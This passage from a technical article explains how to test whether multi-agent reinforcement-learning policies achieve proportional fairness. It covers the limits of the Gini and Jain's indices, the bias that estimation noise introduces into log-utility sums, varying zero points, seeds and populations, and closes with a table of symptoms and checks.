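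The indices also ignore how much there is to share. Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, who use Jain's index as a pass-or-fail test, acknowledge that rewards of (3, 1, 2) and (6, 2, 4) get the same score, though everyone is better off with the second. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator of the Gini coefficient to avoid dividing by zero. With that constant, a population that has exhausted its resource and has nothing left scores 0, perfect equality. (The paper does report average resources as well.)

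This also happens, less severely, in real experiments. In Kim and Sycara's version of Harvest, agents trained to dislike inequality had the best Gini coefficient, 0.087 against 0.093 for FCGrad, but performed poorly on average return, geometric mean and minimum return. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* notes that selfish agents can end up more equal simply because they all compete for the same rewards, which may leave the group worse off.

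A third limitation is that the indices depend on what the tester measures. If a flow's utility were the total link capacity it uses instead of its rate, the proportionally fair allocation would give every flow 2/3 and score a perfect 0. *QoS-Aware Token Scheduling and Private Data Valuation for Multi-Modal Agentic Networks* (2026) computes both indices on reward per unit of contributed data, which makes sense when contributing more data entitles a participant to more reward. Proportional fairness would express the same idea with weights.

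A low Gini coefficient means the agents got similar amounts, but they might all have been able to get more. A high Gini coefficient in long-run values counts against proportional fairness if swapping the agents leaves the set of achievable utilities unchanged. The proportionally fair utilities are unique, so in that case they must be equal. This condition holds in CleanUp with identical agents and random starting positions. Kim and Sycara deliberately gave their agents unequal starting positions, so the inference fails in their experiments.

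In the original CleanUp comparison, the agents trained for proportional fairness harvested more in total, and the harvest was distributed more equally among them. That implies a higher sum of logarithms, but doesn't show that the sum was close to the highest achievable.

Some recent evaluations report more measures. Kim and Sycara give the mean, geometric mean and minimum of the returns, and *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) reports measures of both welfare and spread. In *The Optimization Trilemma*, Nikolíc, Zuziak and Pournaras (2026) coordinate household appliances and shared bikes, and report system efficiency, average discomfort and the spread of discomfort separately. This is sensible for burdens such as discomfort, because maximising a product of utilities doesn't carry over to them directly. The geometric mean is the most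 relevant of these measures for proportional fairness, but the best of seven methods may still be far from the optimum, so the search remains necessary.

### Allowing for noise

A tester usually estimates each value from a sample of episodes. The logarithm of the average return is then too low on average, because the logarithm curves downwards. Let an agent's return have mean μ and variance σ², and let m be its average over K independent episodes. Near μ,

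ln m ≈ ln μ + (m − μ)/μ − (m − μ)²/(2μ²).

The middle term averages zero and the last averages −σ²/(2Kμ²), which is the bias.

If an agent's returns have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the bias over 20 episodes is −4/40 = −0.1. This bias from one agent is more than half the shortfall of the equal split on two links. If the agent's mean were 10, the bias would be only −0.001. Noise therefore makes a policy look worse mainly when some agents have low or erratic returns.

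For a single policy in this example, the random error is about 0.45, which is larger than the bias of 0.1. Averaging over many trained policies reduces the random error but not the bias. With 100 policies and 20 episodes each, the random error falls to about 0.045, while the bias stays at 0.1. Running 400 episodes per policy would cut the bias to 0.005. The tester can also estimate the bias from the sample variance and add it back.

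The estimated gain has the opposite bias. Dividing by a noisy average inflates a ratio by about σ²/(Kμ²), or 20% in the example, so a perfectly fair policy can appear to have a positive G. Picking the best of many alternatives from noisy results inflates the estimated gain further. The tester should therefore measure x and the chosen alternative again on fresh episodes.

The same problem affects training, because the gradient of the sum of logarithms divides by estimated values. Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, control the bias with a multi-level Monte Carlo estimator. Such estimators mostly use small samples and occasionally draw a much larger one to correct for the effect of sample size.

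None of these corrections works when an estimate is close to zero. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 in 10% of episodes and nothing in the rest. In 12% of 20-episode samples, its average is zero and the logarithm is minus infinity. Adding a small constant makes the score finite, but the constant then determines the score. Running more episodes and reporting the uncertainty is better. If rewards are 0 or 1 and an agent gets nothing in K episodes, its true average reward could still be as high as about 3/K, at 95% confidence.

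### Varying zero points, seeds and populations

The test should use the zero point that matters to the agents, not the constant that kept the logarithm finite during training. Several choices are often defensible. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) warns that an unfair starting point can lead to an unfair outcome even if the bargaining from there is rational.

A small shift in a utility's zero point can change whether an allocation is proportionally fair. Suppose the long flow has a guaranteed rate of 0.1, and its utility counts only what it gets above that. The allocation 1/3, 2/3, 2/3 then has a G of 0.86 instead of 0, and the fair rate for the long flow rises to 0.4. The shortfall in the sum of logarithms is only 0.04, so the original allocation remains a reasonable compromise. Reporting both G and the shortfall for each zero point lets readers see when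 an allocation fails the test but is still close to the optimum.

If a different agent monopolises the reward in each training run, averaging across random seeds makes every agent's return look the same. The tester should therefore compute G and the sum of logarithms separately for each trained policy, then report their spread and the worst case. Within one policy, the tester averages each agent's returns over episodes before taking logarithms.

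Unusual starting states can also expose problems that ordinary evaluation misses. Wang and Xie's FairTest recombines recorded episodes, perturbs agents' positions, and uses a trained predictor to choose which cases to examine. In a game where three predators chase one prey, it found 4,523 unfair episodes for one set of policies, against 883 under random testing. The two methods' testing budgets may not be comparable, since the paper reports 20,592 failures in a foraging game from a stated budget of 18,000 episodes. The counts don't estimate how often unfairness occurs in normal use, and an episode can be unfair even when the agents' expected returns are fair. But the same kind of search could be used to find starting states with a large shortfall in the sum of logarithms instead of a low Jain's index.

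Finally, the tester should change who takes part. If a second short flow joins the first link, the long flow's fair rate falls from 1/3 to 1/4. A policy that keeps giving the long flow 1/3 and splits the rest of that link equally between the two short flows has a G of 0.5. If the utilities come from agents' own reports, passing the test shows only that the outcome is fair according to those reports, and exploitability needs a separate check.

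### Symptoms and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| G stays above zero even at the exact optimum | The options are indivisible, so a proportionally fair one may not exist | Allow lotteries, or compare products of utilities directly |
| G is large but the sum of logarithms barely improves | The bound is loose | Mix the outcome with the alternative and measure the improvement |
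| The Gini coefficient and the total are both low | Everyone is doing badly | Compare each agent's utility with what other methods give it |
| The sum of logarithms is finite although an agent gets nothing | The software adds a constant or a floor | Repeat with a constant ten times smaller |
| The score rises as evaluation episodes increase | The logarithm of a noisy average is biased down | Use more episodes or correct for the variance |
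| Multiplying one agent's rewards by ten changes the outcome | A constant inside the logarithm, or an α other than 1 | Remove the constant or scale it to each agent, and confirm α |
| Averages across seeds are equal but single runs are not | Different agents win in different runs | Test each trained policy separately |
| The policy fails when agents join or leave | Training covered only one population | Test and retrain with varied populations |
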